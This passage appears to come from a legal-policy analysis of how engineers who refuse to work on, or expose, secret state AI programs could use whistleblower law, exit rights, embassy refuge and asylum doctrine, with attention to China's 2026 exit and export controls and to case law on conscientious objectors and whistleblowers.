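Europe has binding rules on whistleblowing and AI, but they mostly do not cover state AI programs. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to protect people from dismissal and other retaliation if they report certain breaches of EU law. It leaves responsibility for national security with the member states and does not override their rules on classified information. The directive may well protect an engineer who reports that a company's product breaks EU safety rules, but an engineer who reveals a classified targeting system would probably have to depend on national law, which may treat the disclosure as a crime.

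The Council of Europe, which is larger than the EU and separate from it, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. States that join don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still be consistent with international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. A military laboratory could therefore ignore it, and an intelligence agency usually could too. Ordinary police surveillance is harder to exempt, but a government that wanted to run something like the IJOP would have an incentive to label it national security.

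The European Commission plans more safeguards for scientific freedom in a European Research Area Act, according to The Brussels Times' *Global threats erode trust in science, EU warns on Academic Freedom Day*. Other texts address secret programs more directly, including the Tshwane Principles on national security and information, Council of Europe calls for whistleblower asylum, and some proposed AI treaties, but none of these binds governments yet.

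### What the two engineers could invoke

The engineer who refuses should start with her managers. She can cite paragraph 16(a)(iii), ask to leave the project, and ask whether her employer has ever specified an exception that covers the work. This carries little risk if the laboratory cares about its reputation abroad. Otherwise it may only mark her as a troublemaker, and she might be safer giving a personal reason for resigning. If her country has ratified the Covenant, she can also argue in court that it protects her right to withdraw.

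Her colleague can cite the responsibility to report. He may also be able to use paragraph 32 of the Recommendation, under which managers should heed researchers' warnings about hazards to anyone their work is likely to affect. Once he goes to a journalist, he needs a right to disclose as well as a right to object. Xanthaki's report as UN special rapporteur on cultural rights, *Right to participate in science* (2024), bases participation in science partly on article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression. China has signed but not ratified the covenant. However, special rapporteurs can write to a government about an individual regardless of which treaties it has ratified.

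Since 1978, UNESCO has had its own procedure for complaints about violations of rights in education, science and culture. According to Symonides and Volodin, a complaint can come from the victim or from any person or organisation with reliable knowledge of the case, so a former supervisor abroad could file one on behalf of a detained engineer. Complaints can't be anonymous. If a complaint is admissible, a committee of the Executive Board works confidentially with the government to find a solution. Confidentiality suits refusers better than whistleblowers, because a refuser's parents may be safer without publicity, while a whistleblower may want as much publicity as possible.

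Between 1978 and 1995, the committee accepted 468 cases as admissible, and 283 of them (60%) were solved. Some people were released from prison, and others were allowed to leave their country. These figures are UNESCO's own and are three decades old. They exclude rejected complaints and don't show how many cases would have been solved without UNESCO. The procedure can't compel a government to act, so it probably works best when holding a person causes the government more trouble than benefit. A government might let a junior engineer leave under those conditions, but it has far more reason to keep the chief designer of a secret system in the country.

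## Leaving the country

Scientists can't be refugees in their own country, so in most cases their protection depends on whether they can leave. If a government can take an engineer's passport before she leaves, it has little need to contest her asylum claim to keep her quiet.

### China's exit controls

China's new border rules, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4, in the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives officials three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving:

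- The person has broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry and other central departments decide these cases.
- The person has returned to China after illegal acts abroad that endangered national security or interests. The ban lasts six months to three years from the date of return.
- The person has served a term of administrative detention for crossing the border illegally or obtaining travel papers by fraud. This ban also lasts six months to three years, starting when the penalty ends.

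Song and Guan (2026), in an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, note that an exit ban imposed on the technology ground has no fixed term. The authority that imposes a ban must explain it in writing and tell the person how to challenge it, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Someone from a secret AI program would probably fall under that exception and might first learn of the ban at passport control.

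Lawyers disagree about how far the rules reach. Song and Guan hold that nobody may be stopped from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, since the technology ground requires a violation. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note from a Japanese export-control advice centre, treats Article 4 as a clear legal basis for a ban wherever national security may be at risk, even if the person has broken no specific export rule. The wording favours Song and Guan, but an engineer who refuses the work can still resign without breaking any rule and be unable to leave. The Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, already lets central departments stop anyone who may endanger national security. China's secrecy law also requires staff in classified posts to get approval before going abroad, and restricts their travel for a period after they leave the job.

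Officials have also kept AI specialists in the country without relying on the new rules. CISTEC cites reports that in March 2026 the authorities barred the chief executive of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, from leaving while they looked into its sale to Meta. A Taiwanese official quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) said that the new rules "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal basis.

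Most leading researchers are more likely to face a less visible form of control. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun to require some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. Previously, some AI engineers only had to report their trips. According to the version of the report carried by ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), officials chose people by their importance to the country and not just by seniority or workplace. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports.

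Song and Guan distinguish these arrangements from a formal exit ban. A public official who travels without her employer's approval generally commits an internal disciplinary offence, but border police can stop her only if a competent authority has imposed a ban. The distinction could matter to an engineer only if her employer is not holding her passport.

In September, the spouses and children of some executives in AI and chip-making began to need approval even for short trips, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report summarized in Taiwan by 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*. The measures were not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether they applied to the relatives of every restricted specialist, but officials planned to add more people over time. Nobody outside the government can say how many families are affected. Specialists in those families can no longer rely on the obvious way to protect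 relatives from threats, which is to send them abroad on holiday before leaving themselves.

### How the draft export controls could widen the bans

On 16 October 2026 China published a draft list that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export controls. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited technologies would include the core technologies of AI agents that serve national defence and core government affairs, and of large models trained on key sensitive national data. Many state AI programs would fit one of those descriptions.

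The draft regulates technology and does not itself stop anyone from travelling. But breaching export-control rules is one of the grounds for an exit ban, and a longer list of controlled technology gives the two engineers more ways to breach those rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the proposals cover deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but not access to models through programming interfaces. Conversations are harder to classify. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether oral communication, remote access or a portable device could amount to a transfer of controlled technology. If talking can count, an engineer who explains to a foreign colleague why she left a targeting project might have made a prohibited export. The whistleblower almost certainly would have, and he would face more serious consequences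 than an exit ban.

EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have already had to register some technology transfers in advance since the day the draft controls appeared. Rules on outbound investment, in force since July, also restrict sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. These restrictions would make it harder for a sympathetic manager at a Chinese firm to move an engineer to a foreign office before the engineer refused any work.

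The government gives a more ordinary explanation for the exit rules. According to a question-and-answer text that Zhitongcaijing (2026) published on the day of the announcement, more Chinese people are travelling, some leave under false pretences to work in gambling or telephone fraud or are tricked into it, and others illegally transfer technology abroad. The internet regulator has said the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not those with legitimate reasons to travel (ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026)). China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reports that officials defend the export list as a way to protect core technologies while keeping the economy open.

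Much of this is reasonable, because scam compounds in South-East Asia do trap Chinese workers and many governments control the export of sensitive technology. But neither concern explains why an executive's child should need permission for a short trip. That requirement makes more sense as a way to ensure that the executive comes home. It is not yet known how officials will use the formal bans. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn this only from actual cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

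### The right to leave, and limits in other countries

Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone "shall be free to leave any country, including his own". A state may restrict this right by law where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The covenant that protects scientific freedom does not explicitly list national security as a ground for limiting that freedom, so a government with a secret laboratory can more easily justify stopping its scientists from leaving than restricting their scientific freedom.

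Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state must show that keeping a particular person in the country is necessary and proportionate. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, wrote in its General Comment No. 27 (1999) that a state fails this test if it stops someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. That closely matches the case of an engineer who refuses to work on a state AI program, since her knowledge of secrets is the only ground her government has for keeping her. But the comment isn't binding in itself, and China has never ratified the covenant.

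Russia has ratified a treaty that protects the right to leave one's country, but its law allows the authorities to keep a person with access to highly classified information in the country for up to five years after that access ends. A commission can extend the period to ten. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a former rocket engineer whom Russia had refused a passport for foreign travel. The court observed that he could have passed on his secrets without going abroad or even meeting anyone. The same is true of an AI engineer with an internet connection, which undermines much of the security case for exit bans. Some of that case remains, because a foreign laboratory gains more from employing the engineer for five years than from one message. Russian scientists can no longer bring new cases of this kind, because Russia left the court's jurisdiction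 in 2022.

Democracies usually control travel through conditions of employment. People with American security clearances have to report private trips abroad and normally need approval for them. An engineer who travels without approval may lose her clearance and her career, but she can usually still leave the country. Some democracies go further. Israel barred the nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu from leaving after his prison sentence, and the United States revoked Edward Snowden's passport in 2013 after he had left, which stranded him in a Moscow airport for more than a month.

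Even where the right to leave works in practice, no treaty gives an engineer a matching right to enter the country of her choice. She may therefore need one government's permission to leave and another's to enter. There are ways to do without one of these permissions, but most of them don't remove the need for the other.

### Staying abroad after a conference

The simplest way out is to get permission for an ordinary trip, such as one to a conference, and claim asylum instead of going home. Zhang Yabo, the policeman from Xinjiang, was already in Germany when he began his escape.

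An invitation to speak at a genuine conference is much safer for an engineer than an invitation to a workshop that a foreign university has invented to help her. Under Article 3 of the Chinese rules, whoever issues an invitation letter is responsible for its contents, and officials may demand documents and electronic data from the traveller. They can refuse to let her leave if she has made false statements, so an invented workshop could give the border police a reason to stop her.

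An engineer who plans to refuse has to travel before she resigns, while her employer still has a reason to approve the trip. This is awkward if she wants to act openly on her conscience, because she must keep working, or appear to, until she leaves. If nobody has yet classed her as important, moving abroad early for a job or a doctorate is better still. Bloomberg's report suggested that the restrictions may push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, and the same reasoning applies to an engineer who expects to be asked to do something she can't accept.

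Her colleague should leave before anything is published. If he is carrying evidence, a border search could lead to his prosecution. If he speaks out abroad to gauge the reaction and then goes home, officials could treat his speech as harming national security and bar him from leaving again for up to three years.

Leaving through a conference invitation works best for refusers and whistleblowers who are single. Invitations rarely include children, and asking to take the whole family may arouse suspicion. Many host countries let recognised refugees bring over a spouse and young children, but the home government can still refuse to let them leave. A married refuser may therefore reasonably decide to stay. If a married whistleblower leaves alone, the government can use the family left behind as leverage.

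### Humanitarian visas

A humanitarian visa lets people in danger travel legally to a country and seek protection there, so they don't have to pay smugglers or pretend to be tourists. Governments have wide discretion over who gets one. Switzerland stopped accepting asylum applications at its embassies in 2012 and now issues humanitarian visas to people whose life or physical safety is in direct, serious and concrete danger. German law allows admission from abroad on urgent humanitarian grounds or to protect Germany's political interests, and Germany used this provision to admit Russian dissidents after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

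Conditions like Switzerland's suit neither engineer well. The refuser may have lost only her job so far, and she may be in a cell by the time the danger is concrete. If she waits in a neighbouring country, a consular officer may decide that she is already safe. The whistleblower can prove the danger once his evidence is public, but by then he would have to get past the police outside the consulate to apply.

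A host country that wanted to help would have to decide early and in secret, and issue visas to the whole family at once. Neither humanitarian visas nor ordinary work or visitor visas lift an exit ban, but the ordinary ones might be better, because any border officer who opens the passport can tell from a humanitarian visa what its holder intends to do.

### Refuge in an embassy

An embassy is the only foreign protection the engineers can reach without crossing a border. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961), local police may not enter without the consent of the head of mission. However, the person inside is not legally a refugee. Outside Latin America, which has its own treaties on diplomatic asylum, few governments accept a duty to let such people travel safely to the airport. The proposed safe-conduct clauses in AI treaties would create that duty. A partial precedent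 is the UN's 2002 demand that Iraq let its weapons scientists go abroad for interviews.

The closest case is that of the astrophysicist Fang Lizhi, and it is hopeful, though slow. The Chinese government blamed him for encouraging the 1989 protests. After the army's crackdown, he and his wife, Li Shuxian, entered the American embassy in Beijing and lived there for just over a year before China let them leave. In 2012 the blind legal activist Chen Guangcheng spent six days in the same embassy. Within weeks he flew to New York with his wife and children, but a Chinese court later jailed his nephew.

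An insider fared much worse that year. Wang Lijun, a former police chief with damaging information about a senior politician, spent about a day in the American consulate in Chengdu and then left in the custody of Chinese officials. A court sentenced him to fifteen years in prison for crimes that included defection. He was implicated in serious abuses, which made him hard to defend, but an engineer who had helped build a detention system might have a similar problem.

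A host country can also withdraw its protection. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, lived in Ecuador's embassy in London for almost seven years until Ecuador ended his asylum in 2019 and let the police in.

An ambassador will admit someone only if that person seems worth a long dispute with the host government. A famous whistleblower might be, but an unknown engineer who has resigned and published nothing probably isn't, and going to an embassy would turn her quiet refusal into a public accusation. Relatives need to enter at the same time, as Li Shuxian did with her husband, Fang Lizhi, because the police can watch anyone who stays outside.

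### Emergency travel documents

Governments can also cancel a passport, or let it expire, after its holder has left. This can strand an engineer in a transit country where she has no right to stay. A state that recognises her as a refugee must normally give her a travel document under Article 28 of the Refugee Convention, unless compelling reasons of national security or public order prevent it. Before she is recognised, the International Committee of the Red Cross can issue an emergency document for a single journey if the destination has agreed to admit her. The country she is in must also let her leave, so the document can't get her past an exit ban at home.

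An improvised travel document may fail even if a sympathetic official issues it. An Ecuadorian consul in London issued Snowden a temporary travel pass while he was in Hong Kong, but Ecuador's president declared it invalid after Snowden had flown to Moscow. An engineer with a family needs a travel document and an agreed visa for each person, ideally before the first of their passports expires. The whistleblower will probably need them sooner, because cancelling his passport is one of the few things his government can do immediately from a distance. The refuser may be able to renew her passport at a consulate for years, as long as she has not applied for asylum and the authorities at home have not taken an interest in her.

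## Asylum for scientists who refuse to take part

The engineer who refused to work on her government's program can apply for asylum once she is abroad, but she may struggle to prove that she needs it. She has published nothing, the police may never have questioned her, and her government may have done no more than accept her resignation. Asylum officials will ask what would happen to her if she went home and whether it would be serious enough to count as persecution. They will also ask whether it would happen because of her political opinion or another of the five refugee grounds, and whether anyone in her country would protect her.

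### Why losing a job is rarely enough

UNHCR's *Guidelines on International Protection No. 10* (2014), which cover people who refuse military service, require only a "reasonable likelihood" of harm, so the engineer doesn't have to prove that the police would certainly arrest her. The US Supreme Court suggested in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) that even a one-in-ten chance could justify a fear of persecution. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, she faced a 20% chance of prison. That would be enough if she could show where the figure came from, but people who leave secret laboratories seldom talk about what happened to them, so she may have no colleague's case to cite.

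The EU's Qualification Regulation, which replaced a 2011 directive in mid-2026, may help scientists who refuse to work on state AI programs a little. According to ECRE (2025), an alliance of refugee organisations, its preamble gives applicants the benefit of the doubt on points they can't document, provided they are credible and can explain why the evidence is missing. Officials may also consider how soon a scientist applied, which could count against someone who first tried to live quietly on a work visa.

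Dismissal alone rarely counts as persecution. Employers in most countries may dismiss people who won't do the work, and an engineer who can find another job has not suffered a grave enough harm. But UNHCR accepts that smaller penalties for refusing to serve, such as losing the right to own land, enrol at a university or use social services, may together amount to persecution if they make life intolerable.

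The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about Afghan women in October 2024. It treated the combined effect of several measures as persecution, and ECRE lists bans and limits on paid work among them. But the Afghan authorities had also kept these women out of education and political life and left them without legal protection from domestic violence. A ban from AI laboratories is far less severe than all of these measures together. An engineer would have a better case if her government had also barred her from all skilled work and expelled her son from university.

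She should have less trouble showing that nobody at home would protect her. If the state is the persecutor, officials in the EU must presume that she would find no effective protection elsewhere in her country, unless the danger comes from an authority with only local power. An engineer from a democracy would find this harder to show. In 2007 Canada's Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Jeremy Hinzman, an American soldier who had deserted to avoid fighting in Iraq, because he had not made enough use of the protections available in the United States. An American who resigned over a Pentagon AI contract would probably fail for the same reason, even if she could show persecution.

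### When refusal counts as a political opinion

A government that punishes an engineer for refusing to work on a state AI program will probably claim that she broke her contract or a secrecy rule. She has to show that her opinions are also part of the reason she is in danger, though in UNHCR's view they do not have to be the main reason. UNHCR interprets political opinion broadly, to cover any view about matters in which the state, society or public policy may play a part. Whether the police should let software choose whom to detain is clearly such a matter.

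The engineer need not have voiced a political opinion, or even hold one, if her persecutors believe she does. *Nexus to civil or political status*, a chapter of a refugee-law textbook, quotes a British judge's comparison with Nazi Germany, where a Jew who rejected Judaism entirely needed protection as much as any Orthodox rabbi. If her managers report her resignation to the security services as disloyalty, she can therefore claim asylum on the ground of political opinion even if she resigned mainly out of fear. She doesn't have to identify the right ground, since officials must consider any that the evidence supports. Her husband may also have a claim, because the authorities may assume that he shares her views.

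Giving a personal reason for resigning may keep an engineer safe at home, but it weakens this part of her claim. If the authorities believe that she left to look after her mother, they have no reason to punish her for her opinions. Under the EU regulation, officials should take account of convictions that an applicant concealed at home, and they cannot expect her to renounce them to avoid persecution. She could therefore argue that her government would order her back to the laboratory and that she would then have to refuse openly. This argument would be more convincing from a specialist with scarce skills than from a junior engineer whom the laboratory has already replaced.

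A scientist with a weak claim might be tempted to strengthen it by denouncing the program after she arrives. The European Council on Refugees and Exiles (ECRE) warns that EU states may now refuse protection, even on a first application, to someone who created the danger solely or mainly to obtain protection. They are still prohibited from sending her back to persecution. ECRE argues that the rule conflicts with the Refugee Convention because the danger is real whatever her motive.

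UNHCR also interprets the religion ground to include moral and humanitarian convictions, and it regards conscientious objectors as a particular social group. A past occupation can also define a group, because nobody can change it. Former staff of a secret laboratory might therefore qualify under UNHCR's approach. EU law also requires the surrounding society to see the group as different, which it is unlikely to do if the public doesn't know the laboratory exists.

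American law is stricter, so an engineer could be refused asylum in the United States on evidence that would be enough in Germany. Since 2005, applicants have had to show that a protected ground is "at least one central reason" for the persecution. In *INS v. Elias-Zacarias* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled against a Guatemalan who had refused to join a guerrilla force, because he had not shown that the guerrillas would persecute him for his political opinion rather than simply for refusing to fight.

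### Soldiers who refuse to serve

Courts have developed much of the law on refusal in cases about soldiers. States may conscript their citizens and punish those who evade service without genuine reasons of conscience. But states must respect freedom of conscience, which according to UNHCR means exempting conscientious objectors or offering them suitable alternative service. If a state offers neither and punishes objectors disproportionately, UNHCR considers this persecution.

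The principle also covers volunteers who change their minds and people who object only to a particular war or way of fighting. It can therefore help an engineer who doesn't object to AI in general or to her country having an army. UNHCR points out that the Refugee Convention excludes people who commit war crimes. It would be inconsistent to also refuse protection to someone facing punishment for not committing them.

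In *Zolfagharkhani v. Canada (Minister of Employment and Immigration)* (1993), the Canadian Federal Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to a man who would not have fired a weapon. He had served 27 months as a tank gunner in Iran's war with Iraq. The Revolutionary Guards later called him up for another six months as a paramedic in a campaign against the Kurds. In the last week of training he discovered that his government apparently intended to use chemical weapons, and he deserted and fled. Canada's refugee board rejected his claim because his job would have been to treat the injured.

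The court disagreed. The paramedic would have treated Iranian soldiers caught in their own gas, and Kurdish prisoners whom the army wanted to question. Both tasks would have materially assisted the chemical attacks. The court presumed that an ordinary law, such as a conscription law, is neutral even in an undemocratic country, so the applicant had to prove otherwise. He succeeded because other countries had condemned chemical warfare and Iran would treat his refusal as an unacceptable political opinion. The court returned the case to a new panel of the board rather than granting him refugee status itself.

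An engineer could use two parts of this ruling. The court accepted that a person can reasonably refuse a supporting role. It also accepted evidence of what the government was likely to do, even though the man had left before anyone used chemical weapons in the campaign.

Under Article 9(2)(e) of the EU's 2011 directive, acts of persecution included punishment for refusing military service in a conflict where serving would involve war crimes or other acts covered by the exclusion clause. ECRE reports that the new regulation changed this part of the law very little, so the court's earlier rulings still matter.

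One case concerned André Shepherd, an American soldier stationed in Germany. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the conditions in which a third-country national* (2015), he left his unit after being ordered to return to Iraq, and sought asylum in August 2008. He had maintained helicopters on his first tour and had not fought. The court held that the rule covers support staff if their work is reasonably likely to provide "indispensable support to the preparation or execution" of war crimes, as EMN Ireland summarises it. But deserting must have been the only way to avoid taking part, so an applicant who could have obtained conscientious objector status will normally fail.

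Ferré Trad, Herraiz Jagerovic and Tejedor Lejona write in *Military Service and International Protection in Europe* (2025) that Shepherd failed the test because he was a mechanic in a regular army that did not systematically commit atrocities. According to Agence Europe's *Court clarifies conditions in which a deserter can become a refugee* (2015), deserters who can't show a risk of war crimes have to show persecution that goes beyond a prison sentence or discharge from the army. Connection e.V. and the refugee organisation PRO ASYL accused the court of siding with "the sovereignty of states waging war" (Connection e.V., *André Shepherd*, 2015).

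The court was more generous to a Syrian known as E.Z., who had left in 2014 to avoid conscription during the civil war. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (2020) held that in a civil war where the army uses conscripts and systematically commits war crimes, officials should assume that any conscript would take part in them, directly or indirectly, whatever his job. E.Z. did not have to declare his refusal to the Syrian authorities, because doing so was illegal and would have put him in danger.

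The judges accepted that people sometimes avoid service only because they fear dying, so refusal doesn't automatically count as a political opinion. But they adopted a strong presumption that it does. According to Courthouse News, they wrote that the authorities would very probably see refusal as political opposition "irrespective of any more complex personal motives of the person concerned".

Ferré Trad and colleagues reviewed a selection of European judgments from 2011 to 2025 and found that national courts apply these rulings with varying strictness. An Estonian court reasoned in December 2024 that Belarus would probably treat draft evasion as dissent. Several courts have seen less danger where the law sets harsh penalties but the authorities rarely impose them. An engineer who cites only her country's criminal code may therefore not convince them.

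### What carries over to a civilian researcher

Article 9(2)(e) applies only to military service in an armed conflict. It doesn't cover a civilian who works for a state laboratory or a contractor, even if the army uses her model to select targets, though it might cover a researcher in uniform. The civilian has to rely on the general provisions against discriminatory measures and disproportionate punishment, and ask the court to apply the reasoning about soldiers to her by analogy.

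Being a civilian can also help an asylum claim. The court in Shepherd's case tolerated prison for deserters because states have a right to maintain armed forces, but they have no comparable right to force engineers to work in laboratories. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits forced labour, with an exception for military service. A government that jailed an engineer merely for resigning from a civilian post could not easily rely on that exception. UNHCR lists forced labour among the violations that may be relevant to a persecution claim. A prison sentence that would be acceptable for a deserter might therefore be persecution for the engineer.

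Most engineers can resign, however, which may be the biggest weakness in their claims. UNHCR considers that a soldier who can get a discharge or reassignment "without retribution" does not normally face persecution. Likewise, an engineer whose laboratory lets her resign has little persecution to fear. But if the government then blacklists her and threatens to prosecute her, she has faced retribution even though the laboratory accepted her resignation.

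A scientist should ask for a transfer before leaving if she can do so safely, and keep a record of the reply as long as it contains no secrets. If asking would bring punishment, she could cite the ruling on E.Z. to explain why she didn't. Her government may point to a law that allows researchers to withdraw, as UNESCO recommends, but Ferré Trad and colleagues found that courts want alternatives to work in practice.

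The Iranian paramedic knew whom his army was fighting and which weapon it intended to use, but an engineer who improves an image-recognition model may not know who will use it or for what. UNHCR thinks people in technical support roles are unlikely to face persecution on this basis without additional factors, such as crimes that are foreseeable or to which their work contributes. An engineer who adjusts the scores used to send people to detention camps could probably show such factors, but a colleague who makes all the laboratory's models train faster might not be able to.

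According to UNHCR, that colleague may also qualify for asylum if he has a genuine objection of conscience, however remote the crimes are. Officials would ask how he came to his conviction and what it means to him, and might look for signs of it in his past behaviour. They should not generally disbelieve him merely because he joined the laboratory willingly, since beliefs can change.

An engineer in a secret program may also be wrong about what she is building. Suppose she thinks her model picks bombing targets when it actually plans supply routes. Officials might believe her objection is sincere, but they would need another reason to expect persecution, such as a harsh punishment for leaving that is linked to her supposed opinions.

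The program may also be lawful. There is no consensus against mass surveillance or AI targeting comparable to the one against chemical weapons. UNHCR expects that claims based on objection to a particular war will ordinarily fail if the war is lawful, unless other factors are present. An engineer who won't work on an ordinary missile-defence system would therefore have to base her claim on her conscience, the severity of the punishment and how her government views her refusal. One who refuses to extend a system like the IJOP has a better argument, because the UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

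### Engineers who contributed before they refused

The more convincingly an engineer argues that a program is criminal, the more closely officials will examine her own part in it. They can apply the exclusion clause if they have "serious reasons for considering" that she committed a war crime or a crime against humanity, which is less proof than a criminal conviction requires. In the Iranian case, the Federal Court of Appeal raised the possibility of excluding even a paramedic if he had stayed and the army had used chemical weapons.

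Working for an abusive government is not enough to exclude someone from refugee protection. *Ezokola v. Canada* (2013) concerned a Congolese diplomat who had resigned, saying he could no longer work for a corrupt and violent government. The refugee board had excluded him as an accomplice in that government's crimes. The Supreme Court of Canada sent the case back and held that exclusion requires a voluntary, knowing and significant contribution to a group's crimes or criminal purpose. Relevant factors include the person's duties and rank, how long they stayed after learning of the crimes, how they were recruited and whether they could have left.

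Suppose an engineer spends three years on a system like the IJOP. In the first year she cleans data that she believes the police will use to trace stolen cars. In the second she trains a model to score residents by how dangerous they are thought to be. At the start of the third she learns that officers are sending high-scoring residents to camps, and she works for eight more months before refusing.

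Her work in the first year would probably not exclude her, because she didn't know what the data was for. The second year is more doubtful, since her contribution was significant and officials would ask what she thought the scores were for. She is most at risk of exclusion for the last eight months. Repairing a login page might be too small a contribution to exclude her, but if she made the scores more accurate, she would probably be excluded unless she had no real choice.

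The legal defence of duress is much narrower than the moral excuse of having a lot to lose. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, against the person or someone else. The person must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, without intending to cause a greater harm than the one threatened. An engineer who stayed because she would have lost ten years' salary has no defence of duress, though she might have one if the police had threatened to torture her husband. Her managers' orders would not excuse her either if they were manifestly unlawful.

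A scientist who could have resigned without punishment will struggle to prove persecution and to explain why she stayed. If her managers refused to release her and threatened her with violence, she has a stronger claim to protection and a better answer to any charge of complicity.

Under the EU regulation, officials deciding whether the exclusion clause applies must consider the seriousness of the acts, the applicant's individual responsibility and all the circumstances. ECRE argues that they should also consider what exclusion would mean for her. If they find that the clause applies, they must exclude her without separately assessing whether this is proportionate. European states still may not send even an excluded applicant to a country where she faces a real risk of torture, so an engineer could remain in Europe for years without refugee status and without being able to go home.

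The regulation also allows states to refuse refugee status to someone they reasonably regard as a danger to their security. An engineer from a rival government's secret laboratory could easily be suspected of spying, even if she had done nothing that would exclude her from refugee status. If refused status, she would keep some of the Refugee Convention's rights, including access to the courts. ECRE objects that the provision adds a ground for exclusion that the Convention doesn't contain.

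The exclusion clause is likely to affect senior scientists most, because the chief designer of a dangerous program is the most likely to have contributed to it knowingly and significantly. A foreign government that wants the designer to leave may have to admit him by some route other than asylum.

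## Asylum for scientists who expose a program

An engineer who gave evidence to a foreign journalist may be able to use an arrest warrant to prove that his government wants him. But the charge will be disclosing state secrets, which is a crime in nearly every country, including the one where he is seeking asylum. He has to show that his disclosure expressed a political opinion, or that his government thought it did. He also has to show that he faces persecution and not just a trial.

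### When exposing wrongdoing expresses a political opinion

Most of the case law is American and concerns corruption. Immigration judges decide the claims of people facing deportation. The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, reviews their decisions, and regional federal courts can overrule the Board.

Dionesio Grava, a customs officer in the Philippines, exposed smuggling by his supervisors three times. After he testified against one of them, callers told him that his days were numbered, and someone poisoned his dog and his monkey. The Board of Immigration Appeals attributed this to personal revenge. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in *Grava v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2000). It held that a whistleblower need not "espouse political theory", and that exposing corruption is political when the corruption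 is inseparable from the workings of government. The Board should have asked whether Grava had acted against a governing institution or only against individuals whose corruption was "aberrational". The court sent the case back without granting asylum.

An engineer would pass this test more easily than Grava did, because a system the government commissioned can hardly be an aberration. The closest case is Yun Jun Cao's. Cao, a paediatrician in the Chinese city of Nanning, testified that in 1999 she learned that nurses at her hospital were killing newborn babies whose mothers had no family-planning permit. A reporter from a Hong Kong magazine asked her for a written account. She sent it by registered mail, which required her name, and the authorities intercepted it. She said they held her for three months, beat her, gave her electric shocks and warned her that she could get ten years in prison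 for sedition.

In *Yun Jun Cao v. Attorney General of the United States* (2005), the Third Circuit held that these events, if true, would qualify Cao for asylum. A special US provision on resistance to population control covered her, but the judges thought that detention and abuse for "exposing and criticizing a government practice" would have been enough without it. It didn't matter that the police had stopped the letter. The immigration judge had disbelieved her, partly because she claimed to be shocked by infanticide when she already knew about forced abortions. The Third Circuit found that reasoning speculative and ordered a new hearing.

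Cao's family had sent her two documents that would help any whistleblower seeking asylum. In one, the security bureau gave the reason for her arrest as a "reactionary article for overseas publication". In the other, her employer dismissed her as "poisoned by Capitalistic anarchism". Both show what the authorities thought of her opinions, which a charge of leaking secrets alone would not.

A persecutor's mistaken belief can also be enough when someone is wrongly taken for a whistleblower. Hayk Khudaverdyan managed staff at an Armenian hotel where the local military police chief complained about the food. When Khudaverdyan answered back, the chief's bodyguards beat him. A reporter preparing an article about leading officials asked him about the incident, and he told her he was too frightened to help. The military police seized him straight after that meeting, beat him, accused him of spying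 and said he was trying to "dishonor the military police".

In the Ninth Circuit's *Hayk Khudaverdyan v. Eric Holder, Jr* (2015), the majority agreed that Khudaverdyan was not a whistleblower, but told the Board to consider whether the police had believed he was. The dissenting judge pointed out that Khudaverdyan himself had blamed the insult to the chief and "nothing else". The ruling could also help the engineer who only refused, if her managers wrongly suspect her of talking to reporters.

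Proving why officials retaliated is usually the hardest part of a claim. In the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of N-M-* (2011), a Colombian administrator at a state health agency had refused to falsify statistics or certify payment for unfinished work. Anonymous callers then threatened to kill her and her son. An immigration judge granted her asylum, but the Board sent the case back. It held that retaliation for opposing corruption is not enough by itself under the stricter American rule in force since 2005, because corrupt officials may only want revenge or want to keep a profitable scheme hidden. The Board told judges to consider how far the applicant's conduct could be seen as expressing a belief, what evidence there is of the persecutor's motive, and how pervasive corruption is in the regime. The Ninth Circuit adopted these factors in *Lkhagvasuren v. Lynch* (2016) and ruled against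 a Mongolian whistleblower who had no evidence that anyone had retaliated against him because of his beliefs.

A government can similarly argue that it is punishing an engineer for the leak, whatever he thinks of surveillance. He would then need evidence like Cao's, or like the Chinese authorities' description of the policeman Zhang Yabo as a traitor.

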